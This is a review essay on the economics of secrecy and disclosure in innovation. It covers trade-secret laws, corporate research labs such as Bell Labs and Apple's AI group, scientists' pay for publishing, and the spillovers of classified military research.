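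Easier reverse engineering could also reduce what a company can recover in court when someone steals its secret. Courts may base the award on the head start the thief gained over a rival who worked honestly. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, a US appeals court has ruled that the head start depends on when the information could have been reverse-engineered, even if the defendant did so later or never. If AI can reconstruct a program within weeks of its release, the head start may last only weeks.

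### The Uniform Trade Secrets Act

Researchers can use changes in trade secrets law to study what companies do, instead of relying on surveys of what managers believe. In the United States, this law used to come mainly from court decisions that differed from state to state. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law drafted in 1979, gave states a common text, which they adopted at different times from 1981 onward. Researchers can therefore compare companies in states that had adopted the act with those in states that had not.

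Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, scored how strongly each state protected secrets and examined corporate R&D from 1979 to 1998. Larger companies and those in high-tech industries spent more on R&D under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The average drug company spent 3.2% more, and the average maker of computers and office equipment 3.1% more. Makers of soaps and cleaners and of industrial machinery showed no significant change. This fits the standard argument that companies do more research if they can keep the results to themselves, although the effect is modest and limited to some industries.

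The act also seems to have moved inventions out of the patent system. In a second study, *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), Png estimated that the act reduced patents by 38.6%. A stronger law leads companies to keep more of their technologies secret, which reduces patenting, but they also bring out more products, some of which they patent. The fall in patents therefore suggests that the switch to secrecy had the larger effect.

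A state might have adopted the act because its companies were already turning to secrecy, and the trend would then be wrongly attributed to the law. To address this, *Secrecy and Patents* used the states' adoption of other uniform laws. Some legislatures adopt model laws on any subject more readily than others do, and that readiness should have little to do with what local inventors want.

The size of the estimate still deserves some caution, because the drop is very large for a law that did not change the rules on patents. Some legal scholars also dispute that the act strengthened protection. They argue that it narrowed the range of information that courts had protected before, as Hussinger (2026) notes in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*, though economists generally treat the act as having strengthened protection.

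Ganglmair and Reimers found that after trade secrets gained better legal protection, patents on processes fell more than patents on products. Processes are easier to hide, so this difference makes it more likely that companies were hiding inventions and not simply making fewer of them.

It also means that outsiders lost the inventions they were least able to work out for themselves. Ganglmair and Reimers estimate that this could greatly affect follow-on innovation, but their estimate comes from a simulation and depends on how much later inventors would have learned from patents that nobody filed. The wartime secrecy orders provide better evidence on that point.

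None of these studies shows whether companies learned less from one another once patents became scarcer, because neither R&D spending nor patent counts measure that.

### Keeping employees from leaving

The uniform act protects information, but some state courts have gone further and restricted where people who know it can work. In 1994 William Redmond, who managed sports drinks at PepsiCo, accepted a job at Quaker, a competitor in that business. He had not signed a noncompete agreement, and he had promised Quaker not to reveal anyone else's secrets. A court still barred him from the job until the following May, reasoning that he could not help relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans.

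In *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) studied how inventors' patenting changed when courts in their state accepted the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", starting with Illinois in the PepsiCo case. They followed 353,889 US inventors between 1976 and 2003 and counted each one's patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited. They used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare inventors whose state had adopted the doctrine with those whose state had not.

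The inventors' output fell by 4–6% two to four years after a court accepted the doctrine. There was no significant effect after five years, but by then the estimate rested on 11,777 inventors, half as many as at two years. Output did not change where a court rejected the doctrine, which supports the result because a rejection mostly left the law as it was. A narrower comparison of Illinois with seven other Midwestern states also showed a drop, of about 7%. A state-level analysis gave a much larger figure, around 25%, but it is less reliable because it could not adjust for differences between individual inventors.

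Contigiani and colleagues tested whether companies had just switched from patents to secrecy without inventing any less. They compared products with few components, such as chemicals, with complex ones, such as computers. Switching is easier for complex products, because a company with a hundred patents on a machine can easily hide one more invention, while a company whose product rests on a single patent gives up a lot by choosing secrecy. If switching explained the drop in citations per patent, the drop should have been larger for complex products, but it occurred only for simpler ones.

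This evidence against the objection is weaker than it looks. In the survey by Cohen and colleagues, secrecy was the most effective protection for products in food, textiles, paper, petroleum and every chemical industry, all of which are classed here as simpler products, so companies in those industries evidently saw value in it. If they hid their best inventions after the courts made secrecy safer, the patents they still filed would have received fewer citations, as Contigiani's team found.

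If inventors really did invent less, one possible reason is that people who cannot change jobs stop bringing ideas from one company to another. The team tested this by measuring how unusual each patent's combination of technologies was, and found no change. They think it more likely that inventors had less reason to excel. A good patent record helps an engineer get a better job, or a raise for turning one down, but the doctrine ruled out jobs at competitors, the employers most likely to want that engineer. Inventors' patents also became useful across a wider range of fields, as one would expect if they were trying to interest employers who did not compete with their own. The team does not claim that this evidence is conclusive.

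If the explanation is right, the secret-holder itself is harmed. PepsiCo would keep its secret and its manager but get less out of the people who now found it harder to leave. Unlike the harm from losing contact with outside research, this harm would arise even if outsiders had nothing to teach the company.

Png found that stronger protection increased companies' research spending, while Contigiani's team found that it reduced individual inventors' output. These findings seem to conflict, but a company can spend more while getting less from each inventor. The laws also differed, since the uniform act made it easier to punish someone who took a secret, while the doctrine could stop people who had taken nothing. A study that followed both spending and output at the same companies could show how much the findings conflict.

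### The federal law of 2016

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court, in addition to the state courts they could already use. Steptoe's *Trade Secret Litigation Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026) reports more than 1,500 new federal cases in 2025, the most ever, though some would presumably have gone to state courts before the act.

The act took effect everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected states for comparison, so Hussinger compared industries that had relied heavily on trade secrets before the act with industries that had not. Hussinger checked whether each of 7,590 publicly listed companies mentioned trade secrets in its annual reports from 2011 to 2023. In industries that already relied on secrets, more companies began to mention them for the first time. The increase was greatest in manufacturing industries that do a lot of R&D. Among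 companies that had mentioned secrets before, the practice became more common only in services.

A company that starts mentioning trade secrets may not have any new ones. Its lawyers may have started listing secrets it had held for years, to help show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect them.

The study found no significant change in patent applications. Hussinger treats this as a sign that the method works, reasoning that a law about secrets should not affect patenting. But if Png is right, a law that makes secrecy more attractive should reduce patenting, as the uniform act apparently did. The lack of a significant reduction could mean that the federal act changed what companies wrote in their reports more than how they protected inventions, or that patents on new products offset a shift from patents to secrecy. The study does not measure R&D results, so there is still no good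 estimate of whether the act helped or harmed innovation.

### Earlier publication and easier access

Other policies have encouraged disclosure. Until the end of 2000, the US patent office disclosed an application only when it granted the patent. A 1999 law required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, though inventors could opt out if they were not seeking patents abroad.

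*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compares US patents with European patents on the same inventions. The law did not affect the European patents, but it brought publication of the US ones forward by about two years. Later inventors cited the US patents sooner and more often. Some of the faster citation is automatic, because nobody can cite a document they cannot see, but this does not explain the other results. Very similar inventions became less common, while inventions in more distant but related areas came to overlap more. Inventors seem to have duplicated one another's work less and used more ideas from more distant areas.

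The law helped only because people read patents. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger tested this in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2021), using the libraries that gave the public access to patent documents before the internet. After a patent library opened, local patenting rose by 8–20% compared with similar regions, and local inventors drew more on ideas from elsewhere. The size of the effect is surprising because the patents were already public, and the libraries only saved people a trip or a long wait for copies.

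This is especially surprising because executives in the Yale survey rated patent documents only about 4 out of 7 as a way to learn about new technology, well below doing their own research. But those executives worked for large companies, which could presumably get copies of patents without a public library. Small local firms had more to gain from one. Surveys of large companies may therefore leave out the people who lose most from secrecy.

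### Why opposite policies both increased spending

Hegde and colleagues also found that companies raised their R&D spending after the 1999 law, by 4% for each standard deviation of additional delay they had faced between filing and grant. The increase was therefore largest for companies in fields where the law sped up disclosure most. Png found increases of about 3% in two industries after states strengthened legal protection for trade secrets. These findings seem to conflict, since one links more research to disclosure and the other links it to secrecy.

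The explanation is probably that the two laws applied to different inventions. The 1999 law changed when others could read about an invention, but its owner could still get a patent and keep rivals from using it, so companies learned more from one another without losing much protection. The uniform act mattered most for inventions that patents protect badly, such as processes that a rival could use unnoticed. A company that had to disclose such an invention might not have done the research. Disclosure does much less harm to a drug maker with a strong patent than to a company whose advantage is a factory method.

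The two studies also agree less than their similar percentages suggest, because spending can rise for different reasons. After early publication, it probably rises because there is better information about where to look. Stronger secrecy can raise it by improving the chance of profit or by leading several companies to pay for the same discovery, and the amount spent doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

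As in the TopCoder contests, these laws changed the rules for everyone at once, so Png's estimate of R&D spending combines the effects of each company gaining protection and losing access to other companies' inventions. A single company whose competitors keep publishing should find secrecy more attractive than these studies imply, at least until those competitors turn to secrecy too.

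## Corporate research labs and their ties to public science

A company that keeps its own results secret can still read everyone else's, but economists doubt that reading is enough to learn from outside research. If it were, a company in an open field would lose very little by keeping secrets. People may have to do research themselves to understand other people's, and scientists may save their latest findings for those who have something to tell them in return.

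### Learning from outside research

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, understand it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's staff already know. In one experiment they cite, students who knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. A firm's R&D therefore produces inventions and also makes the firm better at using inventions made elsewhere.

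Their model comes down to one equation for a firm's technical knowledge, z:

z = M + γ(θR + T)

M is knowledge from the firm's own research, R is knowledge from its rivals' research, θ is the share of R that leaks out, and T is knowledge from universities and other sources outside the industry. Absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of the leaked knowledge and T that the firm can use, and it rises with M.

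In a hypothetical example, a firm produces 10 units of knowledge, its rivals produce 40, half of which leak out, and universities produce 30. If γ, the share of available outside knowledge that the firm absorbs, is 0.4, the firm absorbs 20 of the 50 units available and ends up with 30. If it then halves its own research and γ falls to 0.2, it produces 5 units and absorbs 10, for a total of 15. The firm saves the cost of producing 5 units but ends up with 15 fewer.

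Cohen and Levinthal could not observe how much outside knowledge a firm can absorb, so they tested whether firms spend on R&D as if this ability mattered. They combined the Yale survey of research executives with the R&D budgets of 1,719 business units from 1975 to 1977. Basic science should be harder to absorb than applied science because it is less closely aimed at a firm's problems, so firms that depend on it should do more R&D. Where executives rated a basic science one point more relevant on a seven-point scale, R&D spending was higher by about 0.19% of sales. For an applied science, it was lower by 0.08% of sales. This evidence is indirect, since industries that draw on physics or biology may also have more opportunities to invent, which could itself raise R&D spending.

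The equation does not by itself support openness, although the theory is often taken as an argument for it. Absorptive capacity comes from doing research, and a laboratory can do a great deal of research without publishing it. A secretive firm learns less from outside only if secrecy lowers γ or keeps some outside knowledge out of reach.

Isolation might lower γ, the fraction of public knowledge that a company can absorb and use. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study of 50 project groups by Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen, which found that groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. As a group develops its own vocabulary and habits, its members communicate more easily with each other but find it harder to understand outsiders. A secretive company could assign a few trusted people to attend conferences and report back, but Cohen and Levinthal think such "gatekeepers"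 work poorly when a field is changing fast, because nobody knows in advance which employees will need what information. A company that falls behind may also lack the expertise to notice that it has.

### The ticket of admission

Rosenberg (1990), in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, asked why a company would pay for findings that anyone can use. One reason is that it needs basic researchers on its staff to judge other laboratories' work. Rosenberg also described basic research as a ticket of admission to an information network. Scientists in the network hear about results before publication and can ask the person who ran an experiment why earlier attempts failed.

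Secrecy could do the most harm to a company's exchanges with outside scientists. If scientists expect one another to contribute, they will be less willing to talk to a company that shares nothing. But the company may not have to share much. It can publish its less valuable findings, or let its scientists discuss methods but not products, and still take part in these exchanges.

### Drug companies and their university coauthors

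The best-known attempt to measure what companies gain from ties to public science comes from the drug industry. In *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, Cockburn and Henderson (1997) measured the closeness of a company's ties by how often its scientists wrote papers with publicly funded researchers, and its research productivity by the number of important patents per dollar spent on research.

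Companies with closer ties to public science were more productive. A later review, *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Cockburn and Henderson, 2001), put the associated differences in productivity at up to 30%. At the top of that range, a company would get 13 important patents from the same budget that gave a less connected rival 10.

Cockburn and Henderson hesitated to conclude that the connections caused this. Companies with many university coauthors also had more star scientists and were more likely to base promotions on a scientist's standing among outside peers. Either could raise productivity without help from coauthors. Causation could also run the other way, since professors presumably prefer to work with a laboratory that is doing well. The coauthorship data covered ten large companies, which makes these explanations hard to separate.

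Promotion based on outside standing could itself be a benefit of openness. Like the funders in Dasgupta and David's theory, managers may need outside experts to judge specialists' work. A company that forbids publication must rely on its managers' judgment or wait for results, which may take more than a decade.

Public science clearly mattered to drug companies. Cockburn and Henderson traced the origins of 21 of the most important drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992 and found that companies had developed only five with essentially no input from publicly funded research. But a company could have learned of most of this research without publishing anything itself. For example, the discovery that an enzyme raises blood pressure was published in journals that anyone could read.

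The 30% figure is a doubtful guide to other fields, even if it is right for drugs. Lim (2000), in an MIT doctoral thesis, found that absorptive capacity varies with the industry, the scientific area and how far a technology has developed. Drug discovery, for example, may depend more on university biology than chip design does on university physics.

### What scientists charge for silence

A closed laboratory also has to find people willing to work without publishing. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) measured the cost of this in pay, and Aghion and colleagues used the pay gap it found in their argument for academic freedom.

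To estimate how much more firms pay scientists when they forbid publication, Stern compared competing job offers to the same person. Comparing the salaries of different scientists would obscure this difference, because the ablest tend to get both high pay and permission to publish. Stern surveyed 107 biologists, most of them postdoctoral researchers, and compared the 166 offers received by the 66 who had more than one offer of a research job. Without adjusting for who received them, offers that allowed publication paid about 3% more, a difference not distinguishable from zero. Among offers to the same scientist, they paid about 25% less. At that rate, a scientist whom an open firm could hire for $75,000 would cost a closed firm $100,000.

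In Stern's model, permission to publish has two opposite effects on pay. Scientists enjoy publishing and accept lower pay in return, but publishing may also make the firm more productive, and the firm may share that gain with its scientists. The 25% pay reduction is the net effect, so the value scientists place on publishing could be higher.

Stern's estimate of the salary discount depends on very few jobs that barred publication, probably about a dozen, because only 123 offers had the necessary salary data and more than 90% of positions allowed publication. When Stern left out academic positions, the discount was smaller and only marginally significant. The direction of the result is believable, and Stern got similar results for other signs of scientific freedom, such as permission to continue earlier research, but the exact percentage deserves much less weight than it usually gets.

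An average can also hide large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would refuse almost any amount of money to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give it up for no extra pay. *The Price of Silence*, also by Sauermann and Roach, describes an earlier survey of 1,400 life scientists, some of whom seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

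A secretive company can therefore avoid paying a premium by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but they may not be the people it most wants. In both surveys, more able scientists demanded more money to stop publishing, and *The Price of Silence* concludes that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. The 2014 survey measured ability partly by candidates' ratings of themselves, which is a weak measure, although graduates of top institutions also asked for more. These answers were also to hypothetical questions, whereas Stern's biologists had real offers.

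The overall pay gap between universities and industry is a poor substitute for these measurements, because different kinds of people choose the two careers. In *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, Balsmeier and Pellens (2016) found that adjusting for those differences reduced the gap from 28% to 13%.

### When rivals read the papers

Rivals can also use what a company publishes, and this seems to affect how much research the company does. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer linked about 800,000 papers by company scientists, from 1980 to 2015, to the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own patents cited it and less when rivals' patents did.

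The study by Arora and his coauthors is some of the best evidence that openness hurts the company that practices it. It also fits Png's finding that some companies spent more on R&D once the law protected their secrets better. It is compatible with Shvadron's finding that companies invest more in science when outsiders build on their papers, because Shvadron studied follow-on research, while Arora and his coauthors studied inventions by competitors. Professors and competitors read the same journals, so a company may welcome a professor who extends its work and still regret publishing it when a competitor turns it into a product.

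*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), by Arora, Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, found that scientists at large companies published less and less between 1980 and 2006 in a range of industries. The stock market also came to value a company's scientific research less, while the value it placed on patents held steady.

A company that publishes less may be hiding its research or doing less of it. Arora and his coauthors think changes in publication habits are unlikely to be the main reason corporate papers declined. Inventors were still using science, so it had not become useless, but companies apparently saw less benefit in producing it themselves. If so, the decline mostly reflects a change in who does research and is a poor measure of growing secrecy.

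A more recent paper from the same group, *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), separately estimates how new knowledge in papers, trained PhDs and university inventions affect R&D at established companies. Funding for these depends partly on the politics of congressional committees, which provides variation largely unrelated to what companies want. More PhDs led companies to do more R&D, while more university inventions led them to do less, perhaps because start-ups used those inventions to compete with them. New knowledge in papers had little or no effect by itself.

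This suggests that established companies acquire outside science mainly by hiring people who know it, whereas the simplest version of the argument about absorptive capacity says that they benefit by having good scientists who read the literature. Secrecy may then harm a company more by hurting recruitment than by limiting its access to papers. A closed company can still hire new graduates, but what they learned at university becomes more dated each year. Unless they stay in touch with their field, the company has to keep hiring to stay current.

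### Bell Labs and the transistor

Researchers at Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone monopoly AT&T, built the first transistor in December 1947, and the laboratory later taught its rivals how to make it. Michael Riordan and Lillian Hoddeson recount in *Crystal Fire* (1997) that Bell showed the transistor to military officials in June 1948, shortly before the public announcement, and worried that they would classify it. The officials considered keeping it secret but let the announcement go ahead.

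In April 1952, more than 100 representatives of 40 companies came to Bell for a nine-day course on transistor technology, according to the Computer History Museum. Each company had paid $25,000 for a patent license. Jack Morton, who led transistor development at Bell, later said that Bell could not make all the technical contributions itself and that spreading the technology was in its own interest.

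Markus Nagler, Monika Schnitzer and Martin Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (2022) that other inventors' use of Bell's transistor patents rose sharply after the licensing began, including in distant fields. The licenses and the course both seem to have mattered, while a later cut in royalties led to no further increase. Since a patent already discloses an invention on paper, the importance of the course suggests that much of what Bell knew was not in the documents. A company that publishes papers but keeps its engineers silent may therefore be sharing less than it appears to.

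Bell could use some of the follow-on inventions. Jack Kilby learned about transistors at Bell in 1952 while working for a small electronics company, and six years later he built an early integrated circuit at Texas Instruments. Someone would probably have invented the integrated circuit anyway, but far fewer people could have tried if the military had classified the transistor.

Bell also had unusual reasons to share. The government had sued AT&T for antitrust violations in 1949, which made it unwise for the company to keep a major invention to itself. And because AT&T had a telephone monopoly, it lost no customers to companies that made transistor radios or hearing aids. Under the model of exchange between rivals described earlier, a firm should share information freely when nearly all its customers are unable to switch to a rival.

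The 1956 settlement of the lawsuit shows how much this protection mattered. It required Bell to license all its existing patents without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation in other industries, where Bell could not shut out competitors, but found no effect in telecommunications.

Both studies measure what outsiders did with Bell's inventions, but neither estimates whether AT&T gained more from better components than it could have earned by keeping the transistor to itself. The case is strong evidence that secrecy would have slowed the electronics industry, but weaker evidence that it would have hurt AT&T.

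### Apple's AI researchers

Apple had much more to lose from helping its competitors, and for years its AI researchers did not publish. In *Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015), Bloomberg's Jack Clark reported complaints from academics that the company had cut itself off from the field. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher in Montreal, said the strongest people did not want to work in a secretive environment, because they wanted to remain part of the scientific community.

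In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor whom Apple had recently hired to direct its AI research, announced at a conference that the company's researchers could now publish. Their first paper came out the same month. It described a way to make computer-generated images realistic enough to train image-recognition software, and won a best paper award at a major computer vision conference in 2017.

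Press reports presented the change as a way to attract talent, and Bengio's remarks make that plausible. Apple later hired prominent researchers from Google, including John Giannandrea in 2018 and Ian Goodfellow in 2019, but it could also offer them seniority, money and a great many users. The case shows that a famously secretive company thought its ban on publishing was worth relaxing. There is no public record of how many candidates turned Apple down before and after the change, so the number of recruits it lost because of the ban is unknown.

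Some researchers left corporate labs even though they were free to publish. In 2025 Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's main AI models, left for Meta. Bloomberg reported that Meta had offered him a pay package worth more than $200 million.

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. Researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more. Many will evidently accept less openness for a good enough job, but these figures do not show how much of the extra pay compensates them for it. If Stern's 25% discount held at the top of this market, permission to publish could save an employer hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on a single researcher. However, that estimate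 comes from job offers to 66 biologists and is hard to apply to AI researchers who earn this much.

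## Classified and military research and its civilian spillovers

Military research has produced a great deal of civilian technology. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, describes how the economist Vernon Ruttan traced the role of military funding in aircraft, computers, semiconductors, nuclear power, satellite communications and the internet. Ruttan estimated that without this funding the first web browser would have appeared in 2002 instead of 1990.

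Military programs bring a lot of money, which may do enough good to hide the harm from secrecy. The record of this research, some of which was classified, can therefore make secrecy look harmless. Suppose a field would produce 100 inventions on its own. A military program pays for another 100, but its secrecy prevents 40 that outsiders would have made. The field ends up with 160, so a comparison with a similar field that got no military money would make classified research look good for invention and would not show the 40 inventions lost to secrecy.

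### What the money did

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat measured the long-run effects of research funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) during the Second World War. OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities and spent about $7.4 billion in today's money. According to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), Gross and Sampat compared the fields OSRD supported in the United States with the same fields in other Allied countries, and American counties that got a lot of the money with those that got little.

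By 1970, US patenting in the fields that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had supported was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France. Within the United States, patenting in the places and fields OSRD favored surged during the war, fell back to its prewar level, and then grew for decades. The growth was concentrated in counties that had patented heavily in those fields before the war, so the funding enlarged existing clusters rather than creating new ones.

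ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) gives figures from a later version of the study. Local clusters where OSRD had funded twice as large a share of patents in the 1940s (10% instead of 5%, for example) produced about 30% more patents by 1970 and had more than twice as many high-tech manufacturing jobs in 1980. The 2020 version found a smaller difference, of 60–65%, in communications and electronics jobs in the 1970s. The two versions measured the funding and the jobs differently, so the size of the effect on employment is less certain than its direction.

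Gross and Sampat's study of OSRD measured the effect of generous funding followed by disclosure, so it cannot show the effect of secrecy alone. OSRD's contractors often worked under secrecy orders, but the government released nearly all their inventions in November 1945, before the long growth in patenting. The results do not show whether the clusters would have grown as much if the orders had stayed in force, or would have grown sooner without them.

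Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied whether government research money encourages or displaces private research, using data on French firms and on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments may give more money to industries that are already doing well, which would make the money look more effective than it is. Moretti and his coauthors therefore predicted each industry's funding from changes in defense research spending. When a government increases its defense budget, an industry such as aerospace gets more money mostly because it always gets a large share, not because its research has become more promising. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led companies to spend 5–6% more of their own money on R&D, and that productivity rose as a result.

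But private spending can rise without knowledge spreading. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, cite a study by Belenzon and Cioaca, who found that companies with government research contracts invest more of their own money because they hope to sell the resulting product to the government without competition. A classified contract could have the same effect even if no outsider learned anything from it. Moretti and his coauthors compared amounts of funding and did not compare degrees of secrecy.

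### Defense and civilian research compared

Comparing defense with civilian research gets somewhat closer to the effect of secrecy, because civilian research is rarely classified. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) identified large postwar changes in five US agencies' research budgets that had little to do with the state of the economy. They found that nondefense research earned the country an average return of 140–210%. The estimates for defense research varied so much with the method that they support no conclusion.

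Fieldhouse and Mertens mention classification as a reason to expect fewer spillovers from defense research, but they note that defense money went mainly to developing and improving products, while more of the nondefense money went to basic research. Basic research would probably have larger spillovers even without classification. Howell and her coauthors report that the vast majority of defense R&D is unclassified. Classification may still cover the most valuable results, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference in spillovers.

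In a follow-up study, *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) looked at productivity in 69 other countries from 1980 to 2019. An increase in US research funding equal to 1% of the existing federal research stock raised foreign productivity by up to 0.6% if the money went to nondefense research and by up to 0.4% if it went to defense. The gains from nondefense research also lasted much longer.

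Productivity followed a similar path in the first decade after defense and nondefense research spending, but the gains from defense research then faded while those from nondefense research lasted longer. Secrecy is one proposed explanation, but it should mainly delay the benefits, which would have made the paths differ in the first decade. The later fading looks more like what would happen if new products go out of date sooner than basic discoveries do.

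### Military patents that anyone can read

Many scholars believed that military technology spreads poorly because of classification, export controls, unusual technical requirements and a small circle of contractors. Schmid tested this belief with patents from the 35 organizations that filed the most military patents between 2006 and 2010, including Boeing, Raytheon and the US Navy. Of their 17,735 inventions, 2,112 were military, such as a system that lets one drone refuel another. The rest were the comparison group.

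Schmid found that military patents received about 3% fewer citations than civilian ones, after adjusting for the breadth of each invention, the number of earlier patents it cited, and the number of countries where its owner sought protection. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data rule out a shortfall of more than about 11%. Outside the United States, the estimated shortfall was about 10%, which was also not significant, but the data are consistent with one as large as 21%. Patents owned by government agencies were cited about as often as those owned by companies.

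These results provide little evidence about classified research because all of the patents were public. Inventions the Navy kept secret could not appear in the data. The same limit applies to *Guns and butter*, a more recent study of technology moving between defense and civilian use, even though it covers more than 116,000 defense-related patents.

Schmid's finding helps explain why the studies of secrecy orders found little follow-on work. If military inventions spread normally once people can read about them, secrecy is a more likely cause than a lack of demand outside the military. The wartime patents that officials reviewed and cleared also suggest this. However, the civilian patents in Schmid's comparison group also came from organizations with large defense businesses. If those organizations are worse than others at spreading their civilian technology, the comparison overstates how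 well military patents spread relative to civilian patents in general.

Schmid suggests that military inventions may overcome barriers because many have unusually wide uses, but does not test this. If this is right, classifying them would do more harm than classifying an average invention.

### Air Force contests with open topics

Howell and her coauthors studied a different kind of openness. Until 2018, the US Air Force specified exactly what it wanted in its research grant competitions for small businesses, such as a durable coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. That year it also began holding "Open" competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

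Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those ranked above a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so the difference in their later outcomes is a good estimate of the effect of winning a grant. The main analysis covers 2,283 companies that applied from 2017 to 2019 and had never won such a grant before.

| Outcome by early 2023 | Average chance in the sample | Increase from winning an Open award |
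|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant program | about 17% | 11 points |
| Venture capital investment | about 7% | 12 points |
| Any patent | about 11% | 9 points |
| A highly original patent | about 4% | 7 points |

Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It only made a company more likely to win another grant from the same program. The difference may be partly because open topics attract younger companies from places like Silicon Valley. But open topics also worked better for companies that had applied to the conventional program before, and conventional topics did better when the Air Force described them less narrowly.

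This was a test of open topics rather than declassification, since neither program's grants funded classified work and companies in the open competitions did not have to disclose more than the others. The results still bear indirectly on secrecy. The open competitions seem to have worked partly because the Air Force learned of technologies it did not know existed. An agency that keeps its problems secret can describe them only to people with clearances, so it may never hear from a company that has already solved one.

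### Journals and conferences behind the fence

Scientists doing classified work could not publish openly, but they still published within the classified world. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how scientists in the US national laboratories accepted secrecy during the Cold War as a practical and patriotic necessity, and formed a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. The Pentagon had a classified periodical, the *Journal of Defense Research*, which the Defense Science Board examined in its *Task Force on Journal of Defense Research* (1985). Scientists also helped decide what could leave the classified world. *Secret science* (Manley, 1950) explains that they refereed the atomic energy program's disputes between security and openness, though authors often found the wait for their papers aggravating.

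*Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) estimates that the Library of Congress held about 7.5 billion pages and that the classified literature was certainly no smaller and probably much larger. The classified pages include plans, intelligence reports and office memos, so the estimate does not show how much research was secret.

A classified journal can preserve much of what makes open science work. Its authors can get credit from the colleagues whose opinions matter most to their careers, and laboratories can learn which experiments others have already tried. But only people with clearances can criticize the work, and many of them depend on money from the same programs that fund it.

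An X-ray laser project at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the 1980s shows how internal criticism can fail to reach the people funding the research. The laser was meant to draw its power from a nuclear explosion and shoot down missiles. The physicist Edward Teller told senior officials that it was making excellent progress. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, thought this was badly exaggerated and wrote a letter to correct it, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. Outside physicists might have raised the same objections in public if they had been able to see the data.

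Scientists at classified laboratories also lost touch with those outside. The disarmament group LASG reproduces an account in which scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, two other weapons laboratories, said that academics had refused to send them early copies of papers. Most regretted that their secret work had not advanced their disciplines. A critic of the laboratories chose to publish these recollections, and they do not show how common such refusals were. But they fit Rosenberg's idea that scientists have to contribute something to stay in a network.

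### The 1970 case for less secrecy

In late 1969 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force to consider whether military research was too secret. Frederick Seitz chaired it, and its members included Edward Teller. The Defense Science Board (1970) reported that the Pentagon could profitably cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%.

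The task force guessed that tightly controlled information might stay secret for about five years on average, but thought nobody should count on keeping anything vital secret for more than one. Rivals could spy or make the same discovery themselves. Britain and China also soon developed hydrogen bombs, despite great efforts at secrecy by the United States and the Soviet Union.

Secrecy slowed American research by keeping information from people who could have used or criticized it. The task force thought it might impede Americans at least as much as foreign governments, because spies broke the rules that Americans without clearances obeyed. Officials had mostly considered how much an enemy would gain from a piece of information, and the task force wanted them to also consider how much openness would speed up American work.

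The task force recommended that basic research and most early development be open, but that detailed designs and manufacturing techniques stay secret, much as companies protect their factory methods. It considered secrecy most valuable when a weapon was nearly ready to build, because a year or two of lead time mattered most then. It also accepted secrecy for military plans, intelligence sources and the weaknesses of weapons, but warned that hiding a weakness could prevent anyone from fixing it. It recommended that every secret have an expiry date, generally one to five years away. At the time, much top-secret technical information took twelve years to become public.

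The task force gave three examples of the benefits of openness: the release of wartime research on microwaves and computers in 1946, the declassification of reactor research in the 1950s, and the transistor. The examples are plausible, but each field also got a lot of government money, so they have the same problem as the spending studies. The 90% figure is not based on a calculation, and the task force said it had looked at only a few cases in detail.

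The task force found that laboratories doing highly classified work were having more trouble recruiting the best scientists, and one member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within ten years. The task force blamed part of the decline on isolation and a lack of accountability to scientific peers. The Vietnam War had also made weapons work unpopular at universities, so less secrecy might not have brought many of those scientists back.

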